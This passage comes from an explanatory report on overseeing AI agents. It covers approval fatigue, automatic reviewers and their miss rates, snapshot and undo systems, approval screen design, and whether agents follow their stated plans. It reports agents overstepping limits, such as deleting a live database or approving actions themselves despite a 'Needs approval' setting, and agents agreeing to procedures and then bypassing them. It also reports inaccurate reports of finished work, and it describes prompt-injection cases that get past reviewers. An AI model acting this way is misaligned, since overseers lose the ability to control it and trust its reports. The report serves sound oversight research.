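In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 or more requests. If fatigue caused the whole fall and the rate fell evenly, each request lowered *q* by roughly 0.24 percentage points. Suppose 50 other requests each carry an expected loss of $10, as in the example above. An extra request then costs 0.0024 × 50 × $10, or $1.20, in missed errors elsewhere, plus $0.50 for the interruption. At a total of $1.70, even a request that reaches a fresh reader only breaks even. A request about an action that could lose $100 would also cost $1.70 but be worth less than two cents.

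*Oversight Has a Capacity* builds this effect into a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches everything up to a set number of requests, then its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending the reviewer 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue. Two-thirds of the 125 test actions were also dangerous. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary work, so the best share to send there is probably far smaller.

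### When to check a long task

In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) models when such an agent should pause for the user to check its work.

Researchers first watched eight people use agents. Participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest. Checking late makes errors take longer to find and fix, but each extra check also takes time.

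Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the agent will next pause after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*_check + *S* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*ₘ × [(*m* − *i*) × *t*_find + *t*_fix + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *t*_redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *S* is the chance that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right, and *F*ₘ is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one. The sum runs over steps *i* + 1 to *j*. *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task once the user has confirmed step *k*. The four *t* terms are the times to check a result, inspect one step, explain a correction and redo one step. Dynamic programming finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step, where a check always takes place.

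In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task both with the model's intermediate checks and with only one check at the end. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks and 265 seconds without them, a 13.54% reduction, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. These checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

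All the timed comparisons used runs that contained an error. If the agent makes no mistake, a pause can only add time, so the average saving in real use would be smaller, especially with a reliable agent. Participants also compared the model's schedule with only one alternative, a check at the end. A simpler schedule, such as one pause a third of the way through, might have worked just as well.

The model measures only time, so it counts an email to the wrong person as a loss of the few seconds needed to redo the step. It also assumes that users who check a faulty result will find the error, but participants in the first study missed the error in 5 of 40 runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Their schedule is better suited to deciding when a person should review a draft or a shopping basket than when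 they should approve a payment.

### Four ways to ask less

Designers can reduce requests in four main ways, each of which changes a different part of the calculation.

| Method | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | The agent asks only when *L* is large | A routine command can have serious effects |
| Rules written by the user | One decision covers many actions | People often put the decision off |
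| Automatic reviewer | A model replaces the person, so *c* is small and fatigue doesn't lower *q* | It can mistake loose wording for consent |
| Limits and undo | *L* becomes small | Nobody can take back a leaked password |

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a system that sorts actions into tiers by whether they can be reversed and how much damage they could do. The system blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Applied to the branches, it might let the agent list them or delete local copies of merged work, but require it to ask before deleting unmerged branches from the server. It could forbid sending the team's passwords to an outside address. Huang and Zhou propose this design but did not measure how much harm it prevents.

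Tiers help only if actions are sorted into the right ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, an AI model playing a cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 actions safe, while one playing a pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe. The text of a command may also be too little to judge it by, as with "python3 setup.py". Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", which normally removes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but deletes the source code and its history if a file in the project contains an instruction to do so. Sorting by the command's text would put both cases in the same tier.

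### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Yan's August 2026 experiment also tested whether people could make these decisions in advance. One group of 35 people wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They then supervised the same 18 actions as the other groups, which included people who judged every action and people who had help from an AI model.

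In the full sample, after statistical adjustment, the rule-writers still stopped 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, which made 245 cases across the 35 rule-writers. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to requests for approval. People explicitly approved 133 of them, which accounted for most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

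The rule-writers answered 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who judged everything. But five actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically, so the rules themselves saved only about two requests per person. The rule-writers took 129 seconds on average, including the time spent writing rules, compared with 142 for the people who judged everything, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

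Choosing "never" would have helped in one category, reading private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. If everyone had, the share of overreach stopped would have risen from 40% to 54%, about the same as in the group with the AI model. But participants could not know this in advance, and someone who expects to need their agent to read a bank statement has good reason to choose "ask". Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones.

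The experiment does not show why the rule-writers approved so much. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, or the categories may have been too broad. The session simulated a single day, and rules that take time to write might save more time over months.

### How an automatic reviewer decides

An automatic reviewer can judge an agent's actions without interrupting anyone. In Claude Code, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. For most other actions, such as shell commands, Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists this arrangement as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

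The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without written reasoning and is instructed to lean towards blocking. The action runs if the first stage allows it. Otherwise, the second stage examines the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

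In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases of overreach, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the share of the 52 overreach cases that were missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the second stage also released some actions that the first had rightly stopped.

Without the second stage, false alarms alone would produce 20 blocks after about 235 actions, and the requests would return. With it, that would take about 5,000 actions. But the second stage also lets more harmful actions through. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and costs $10,000, these extra misses cost an average of about $1.04 per action, while the second stage prevents a needless block in 8.1% of actions. The second stage is then worthwhile only if a needless block costs more than about $13. Most needless blocks only make the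 agent retry once, so the owner of a critical system might reasonably prefer the stricter first stage alone. If only one action in 100,000 is harmful, the break-even cost falls to 13 cents. All these figures are rough, since 52 cases are too few to measure the miss rates precisely.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a program), the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the existing history on the server. It also sometimes treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of a new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

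Vague requests make the problem much worse. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewer on 128 requests written to leave the target, extent or risk unclear. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones, partly because edits inside the project bypassed the reviewer. Among the actions that did reach it, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The requests were unusually ambiguous, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but "clean up old branches" is closer to these requests than to a precise instruction.

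Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, and reports that it now misses 7% of the artificial attacks devised with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, down from 12%. The reviewer now also receives information on whether a project contains unsaved work before it evaluates a command that could discard that work.

In OpenAI's Codex, a separate reviewer agent decides only on actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). Using the reviewer doesn't change the sandbox's limits on files and network access, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. The reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. For high-risk actions, the reviewer therefore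 again has to judge what counts as consent.

### Making mistakes cheap

An agent often doesn't need to ask before taking an action that is easy to reverse. Suppose the agent copies the 40 branches to an archive before deleting them, and restoring them would take $5 worth of someone's time. Even if the deletion had a 10% chance of being wrong and the user would catch 17% of errors when asked, asking would save less than nine cents on average. The agent should delete the branches and tell the user where the copies are.

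Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can see what changed and return to an earlier state. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks whose commands had hidden destructive effects. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed less input from users. The user must still review the changes at the end and may overlook one deleted file in a long list.

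Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, has an AI reviewer examine the effects of an agent's command before they become permanent. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, then runs the command in the workspace with the network switched off. It gives the reviewer a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed and whether it read a password. If the reviewer allows the command, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

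In one test, a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a tool. The tool also replaced a source file with a comment. Anthropic's reviewer allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested. Caper's reviewer detected the change to the file and blocked the command, and the agent then deployed the project another way.

Across 102 tasks with damage hidden in this way, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper, 62.7% with Anthropic's reviewer and 71.6% with no approval at all. Each task also had a harmless twin with the same command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of these. Without a report of the effects, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The tasks were ideal for Caper because the danger lay in code that the other reviewers did not see. The test also ran Anthropic's system with an OpenAI model as the reviewer. The gap was smaller in a broader set of 682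 tasks, where harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and 14.8% with Anthropic's reviewer.

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent email, a payment or a leaked password. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the cases of actual harm or demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues classified by type. Fixed limits work better for these actions. An agent without access to passwords cannot leak them, and an agent with a $50 spending cap cannot lose more than $50 of its user's money. Huang and Zhou recommend several layers of limits, partly because individually harmless actions can add up to serious damage. Tight limits also block useful work, so someone still has to decide when the agent may exceed them.

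### Does a person help when the stakes are high?

The rule gives a strong reason to ask before an action that could cause a very large loss. If a mistake would cost $1 million and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, asking is worth $50 even if the person catches only 5% of errors. Such actions should also be rare, which leaves the person more attention for each one.

As Wang and colleagues point out, a person may also know things that no reviewer can find in the conversation. A user who is asked about a force-push knows whether they meant "clean up the PR" to include it, which is the question Anthropic's reviewer most often got wrong. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate an AI reviewer in the same way. They also noted in April 2026 that no system they studied relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. This argument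 from industry practice is weaker now that Anthropic has made its automatic reviewer the default.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Wu and colleagues recommend human review of high-stakes actions even when Caper is in use. Neither recommendation is based on a test showing that people catch what the software misses.

The evidence suggests that people may add little to the reviewer's check. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed. Paying attention may not be enough. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues ran tests and inspected the results, but often never produced the evidence that would have exposed the hidden defect. Someone who sees only "make clean && make" also lacks the evidence to spot a problem, however much is at stake.

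A person can therefore be worth asking and still be a poor safeguard. After the reviewer has checked every action, people like Anthropic's testers would catch a further 6 in every 1,053 dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each request costs $0.50, asking them pays only when the possible loss exceeds about $88,000. An owner who knew the system well and caught half of what the reviewer missed would lower that figure to about $9,000. A good backup could matter more than who is asked. If it cut the possible loss from $1 million to $5,000, asking even that owner would no longer pay.

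## What should an approval request show, and what should the person have to do?

An approval request should show the exact action, any restriction the person has set, and what the action would do given the agent's earlier steps. In the main experiment on this, people approved far fewer harmful actions when they saw this information, though they took longer and refused slightly more harmless ones. The evidence is weaker on what people should have to do before they approve. Making them think first has helped in some experiments and failed in others.

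### The right auditor and the wrong file

That experiment comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026), which begins with an invented case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's outside auditor "summary totals only." The agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

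Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier. The researchers call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, the problem is visible in the request.

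Plain wording would not solve this, because the user could understand every word here and still approve the wrong thing. Some of the requests that Zhong and colleagues collected had a different problem, which was that they were unreadable commands.

### Four screens for the same decisions

The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about agents handling email, documents or purchases, for a total of 960 decisions across the study. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's rule.

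The first screen briefly described the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's rule and a full log of the agent's steps in time order. The fourth combined the third screen's facts into a statement of what the action would do.

| Screen | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
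| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's rule and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Approvals of harmful actions fell with each screen, and the share of comprehension questions people answered correctly rose from 57.1% with the short description to 81.7% with the statement of consequences. But the median decision took about twice as long, and people rated the work as more demanding (43.0 on the workload scale, compared with 27.3).

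About 12 of the 31 percentage points of improvement came from people becoming readier to refuse any action, and the rest came from telling harmful and harmless actions apart more accurately. They refused 45.0% of harmful actions with the first screen, the short description, and 75.8% with the fourth, the statement of consequences. Their sensitivity (*d′* in signal detection theory) was 1.26 with the first and 1.77 with the fourth. If it had stayed at 1.26 while they refused 14.2% of harmless actions, as they did with the fourth screen, they would have refused about 57% of harmful ones, 12 points more than with the first screen.

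The benefit of the last step, which only rearranged the facts, is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful actions with the statement than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the statement may have made no difference. The benefit of adding facts is clearer. Approvals of harmful actions fell by 22.5 points from the first screen to the third, and a similar margin of error would still leave a fall of at least 10 points.

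The statement may be worth using even if it only saves time. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log, though the interval for this difference nearly includes zero. The statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with each screen, perhaps because one sentence cannot explain such a chain.

These rates do not apply to daily use, because half of the requests were harmful and the volunteers soon had reason to expect trouble. Even if the rates stayed the same, the tradeoff would be different if only one request in 1,000 were harmful. For about every 3,200 requests, replacing the short description with the statement would then stop one more harmful action, cause about 190 more needless refusals and, if the medians are close to the averages, add 15 hours of reading. That could be worthwhile for sending files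 outside a company, but hardly for every edit to a draft.

### Four principles for the screen

The fourth screen follows four design principles, and the first is to restate the user's intent. The screen shows the restriction in the user's own words, so they don't have to remember what they said an hour earlier.

The second principle is to tie the approval to the exact action. The screen names the tool, file and recipient, and if any of these change, the system must check the action again. The action that runs can differ from the one the person approved, so the system that executes the action should supply the text on the screen.

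The third is to spell out the consequence for the user. In the invoice case, the screen shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The user then decides whether this breaks the rule. With "summary totals only" displayed above, this is much like a hearback, in which the user compares two short statements.

The fourth is to keep every claim checkable. Each part of the statement links to the recorded steps behind it, and the screen shows where evidence is missing. Research on explanations supports making these checks easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking an answer took less effort than doing the task.

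The principles would also help with the branches. Suppose the user has told the agent to leave the payments team's branches alone, and the agent asks to delete every branch listed in old.txt. A request that names only the file looks harmless. A better request would repeat the user's rule, state that six of the 40 listed branches belong to the payments team, and link to the names of those six branches.

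The request should probably also state whether the user can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners care about this and about being able to work out afterwards what happened. The four-screen experiment tested neither kind of information.

### Where the statement comes from

A statement of consequences can't be more reliable than the record it is based on. In this system, separate software records what the agent does and where each file came from, without relying on the agent's own account. If the agent writes a new file after reading three others, the new file inherits the history of all three, even if the agent copied from only one. This cautious rule keeps sensitive sources in the record, but it can make a harmless file look suspicious.

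The researchers tested this software without people. Of 120 staged violations, it detected 107, missed seven and reported incomplete evidence for six. It raised false alarms in five of 120 harmless cases. It detected 69 of the 80 cumulative violations when it could compare actions with the user's own rule, but only 30 without that comparison. When part of the record was missing, it detected 51.

The same software can block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, blocking reduced the number of runs in which a harmful action went ahead from 52 to 6 out of 120, a drop of about 88%. The agent also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, 100 instead of 104. By comparison, people using the best screen refused 76% of harmful actions. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it supports letting software stop the violations it can establish. The researchers suggest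 sending people the cases with incomplete evidence, along with an explanation of what is missing.

### Faster checking and false confidence

Better displays can also make people too confident. The last experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* had another 12 people judge answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong. For some tasks, participants saw the agent's usual record of steps and screenshots. For others, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, marked with green ticks, yellow question marks or red crosses, and a list of the agent's assumptions. Both lists linked to the relevant parts of the record.

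When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was only slightly higher with the new display, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came entirely from two fewer rejections of correct answers.

Participants were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.64 with the old one. For the correct answers they accepted, the averages were 4.71 and 5.05. With the old display, doubt was a useful sign that an accepted answer might be wrong, but with the new one people were about equally confident in right and wrong answers. These averages come from few judgements, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

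The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. If the agent's record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display marked it with a tick. One participant said the tick made the system seem completely certain.

In the four-screen experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the statement of consequences than with the log. This may be because the statement described an effect without judging the work, while a tick marks part of the work as right. But every statement in the experiment was correct. The researchers recommend testing whether people notice deliberately wrong or incomplete statements. Until someone runs that test, the better match is weak reassurance.

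### Deciding before seeing the agent's view

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI gave wrong suggestions for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

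When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately and 48% of the time with one of the three forcing steps. The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with a forcing step, but people with no AI did better, at 49%. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

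The forcing steps may also have made people worse at accepting good advice. Across all meals, participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without one. The AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, so these averages imply that forcing steps reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If all mistakes were equally bad, forcing steps would help only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. They could still be worthwhile at much lower error rates for an agent's riskiest actions.

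Deciding first can also fail if people see the AI's view before their answer becomes final. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge criminal cases from witness statements. In one case, the supposed AI system contradicted the evidence. On that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards.

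The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% gave the right answer at this stage, compared with 34.2% in the other group, and that difference could be due to chance. Many had reached the right answer on their own and then abandoned it. An approval system might therefore do better to save the person's first answer and have software compare it with the agent's proposal. If the two differ, the system could hold the action while the person looks at the evidence.

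Less evidence supports asking people questions about an agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. Before their final review, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

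People who answered questions about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered questions about changes to the plan. But neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the paper's conclusion that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance is too strong. In one adjusted analysis, people who answered questions about assumptions had 55% lower odds of accurate feedback than those who answered none. That analysis also reverses the raw results on which tasks were hardest, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards, in which case the analysis would favour the questions. Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question as the most helpful, though it did not significantly reduce their acceptance of faulty work.

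Forcing steps have also failed in a more serious setting, decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three such steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into these decisions.

### Typing the amount or the recipient

Asking the user to type an answer can make them pause and give the software something to check. In hospitals, typing a patient's details prevented more wrong-patient orders than clicking to confirm them. An agent about to pay a bill could ask, "How much do you expect to pay, and to whom?" before showing its own figures. If the user types $48 and the agent has prepared a payment of $480, the software can stop it. Asking first matters because a user who only copies $480 from the screen may not notice the extra zero.

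The user has to know the answer, though, and typing it checks only that one fact. In the invoice case, the user could type the auditor's address correctly and still send the wrong file, so asking what the file should contain would be more useful.

Hospitals tested typing as a way to confirm patients' identities, so its value for approving agents' actions is an inference. A user who has to type the same answer 50 times a day may also stop thinking about it.

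### One approval for one payment

European payment law already ties approvals to exact actions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers payments that require strong customer authentication, which combines at least two of something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the bank or other payment company must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication produces a single-use code valid only for that amount and payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. If a customer approves €60 for a florist, the code cannot authorise €600 for the florist or €60 for anyone else.

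This protects the customer's decision after they make it, but does not stop them from approving a mistake. If an agent chooses the wrong hotel and the customer does not notice, the code will authorise the wrong booking. The payee can also be hard to check. The European Banking Authority (EBA) notes that the regulation does not specify how to identify the payee, and that an account number is one option. Most people would recognise a florist's name more easily than its account number.

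Large batches are harder still. One approval can cover many payments if the code is specific to their total and to the named payees. But a batch might contain thousands of account numbers, as noted in a question submitted to the EBA, and nobody is likely to read them all.

The regulation also reduces the number of approvals. A customer must authenticate when adding a payee to a trusted list, but the bank may then let payments to that payee through without asking again. The same applies to later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. Online payments of up to €30 can also skip authentication, as long as those made since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Banks with low enough fraud rates may exempt other payments they judge to be low-risk. An agent could use similar limits, requiring full approval for a new recipient and none for a small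 repeat order.

The European Union is now revising these rules. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but it is not yet law. Some payments can skip strong authentication because the merchant initiates them. *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026), a short commentary on the Council's text, explains that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request would not qualify, though a standing mandate that the customer gives directly to the merchant still could.

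### How long should a yes last?

A request should also make clear whether approval covers one action, the current task or all future work. Wang and colleagues warn that "always allow" choices keep widening what an agent may do, and no production system they studied has a systematic way to narrow it again. They cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from Replit, a coding company, deleted a live database. Its settings had given it write access to live data during a development task.

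Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder after granting it. New sessions did not inherit the permission, but reopening an old session restored it. They also reviewed 21 permission systems proposed in research, of which only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

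Users may not know who made a decision. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it sometimes approved an action itself without notifying them, such as creating an email draft. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their instruction. Creating a draft is minor and reversible, and the product may have changed since, but a user who chooses a setting called "Needs approval" would reasonably assume that anything the agent did without asking did not need approval.

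## Do agents do what they say, and report what they did?

Agents nearly always take the single next action they announce, but they often depart from longer plans, and their reports of finished work are often wrong. A principal who carefully checks a restatement, a plan or a report has checked only the agent's words, which can differ from the facts in three places.

| Link | What should match | How it could fail with the branches |
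|---|---|---|
| Reasons to words | What drives the agent, and the reason it gives | The agent says it chose branches by age, but it followed a note it found in a file |
| Words to actions | What it says it will do, and what it does | It announces that it will delete merged branches, then deletes unmerged ones too |
| Actions to report | What it did, and what it says it did | It reports 40 deletions, although the server refused six |

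Any of these mismatches could be an error or deception. An agent that counts six refused deletions as done may have misread the server's reply. It is deceptive only if it makes the false statement because doing so will mislead. Most of the studies below compare an agent's words with a record of its actions, so they can count mismatches but cannot show which are errors and which are deception. Both leave the principal with a false belief, but giving the agent clearer information can prevent only errors.

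### One decision at a time

A poker experiment gives the clearest measurement of whether agents carry out a decision they have just stated. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had three language models play Texas Hold'em, each against copies of itself. Some players had to reason in writing, state a decision on a separate labelled line, and then submit their move. The move contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek wrote the labelled line in only 62% of its responses, so its figure excludes the other 38%.

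Wang also tried a cruder method, in which a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and usually took the last one as the decision. By that method, Haiku appeared to act against its stated decision in 26.4% of cases and Flash-Lite in 22.0%. But a player weighing a move mentions several options. If it writes that it should raise, although with a weaker hand it would be best to call, the program records "call" and counts a mismatch when the player raises. The program could not find a decision at all in about half of Haiku's responses.

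An approval request that shows the exact command avoids this problem, because nobody has to work out the agent's decision from its prose.

The players' decisions followed less reliably from their own reasons. In a further test, Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. The pot odds are the amount a player must pay to stay in, divided by the size of the pot after that payment, so paying 10 chips into a pot of 50 gives pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means matching the bet. In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so under its own rule it should have raised. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

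Haiku contradicted its rule in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3%), and DeepSeek in 3.1%. Of the errors Wang could classify, these contradictions made up a third of Haiku's and 8% of DeepSeek's. The rest came from poor estimates or close calls. All but one of Haiku's 218 departures were too cautious. That is less striking if the rule usually called for a raise, because any other move would be more cautious. But when Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, the rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, which supports the idea that caution was overriding the arithmetic.

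Nothing here suggests deceit, because Haiku openly gave its reason for ignoring the rule. A good player might also ignore such a crude rule. But anyone who used the rule to predict the move would have been wrong. If an agent says it will delete only branches untouched since March, and its list includes one changed in May, the principal should expect it to delete every branch on the list.

### Longer plans

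*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models that wrote a plan for each task and then worked on it one action at a time, with the plan in view. The tasks included chores in a simulated home, errands on websites and repairs to real software. On three of the four sets of tasks, the models completed every step of their plan in the stated order in 12% to 45% of runs. (The paper's text gives 22% as the low end, but its table includes lower figures.) On the fourth set, made up of website tasks, the table gives 42% to 68%.

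The models kept to longer plans less often. In the simulated home, they kept to between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, between 5% and 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longest.

Slips as rare as those in the poker game cannot explain this. An agent that broke each stated step 1.8% of the time would still complete about 90% of six-step plans (0.982⁶). The difference is that an agent writes a plan before it knows what it will find. If it plans to search three cupboards for a mug and finds the mug in the first, it has good reason to skip the other two.

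The measure is also strict, because one missed step counts as failure. Software matched the agents' actions to their planned steps. On a sample of runs, its results agreed only modestly with those of two human reviewers (0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35), so it is often unclear whether an agent followed its plan.

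Software can make an agent follow its plan by dispatching the steps itself. When Oota and colleagues did this with fixed plans for the household tasks, success rose from 15% to 52% with one model and from 48% to 56% with another, but only from 54% to 55% with the third. Their best result, 92%, came from a method that carries out several plans separately and keeps the best outcome. That method is unsuitable for a live server, where the first attempt might delete something.

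Whether the agent did anything outside the plan matters more to a principal who approved it. Oota and colleagues allowed extra actions between the planned steps, so an agent could follow its plan perfectly by their measure and still delete a branch that nobody had mentioned. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but even the most careful review covers only what the agent wrote in the plan.

Agents depart from their plans in everyday work too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions, 2,646 of which contained both a plan and a record of actions. On average, the agents dropped 27.7% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.74 to 1.35). Many of the departures were therefore probably harmless,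 though developers may have missed some harmful ones.

An agent has less excuse for departing from a procedure that the principal specified and the agent agreed to follow. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes six models that were told how to do their work, such as how to read a set of files. With the default wording, none of them ever complied. In all ten of its trials, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction but bypassed it.

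Other results from the same study suggest that the models disobeyed out of convenience, although their behaviour looks like lying. Compliance rose from 0% to 75% once the models no longer had tools for delegating work. They also complied 97% of the time when asked to keep an audit trail. An agent that intended to disobey when it agreed would have had less reason to change its behaviour when a shortcut disappeared. A principal cannot tell from the conversation whether an agent that agrees every time will comply.

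### Reasons that agents leave out

An agent can also do what it says but give the wrong reason. Researchers test for this by planting a misleading hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it.

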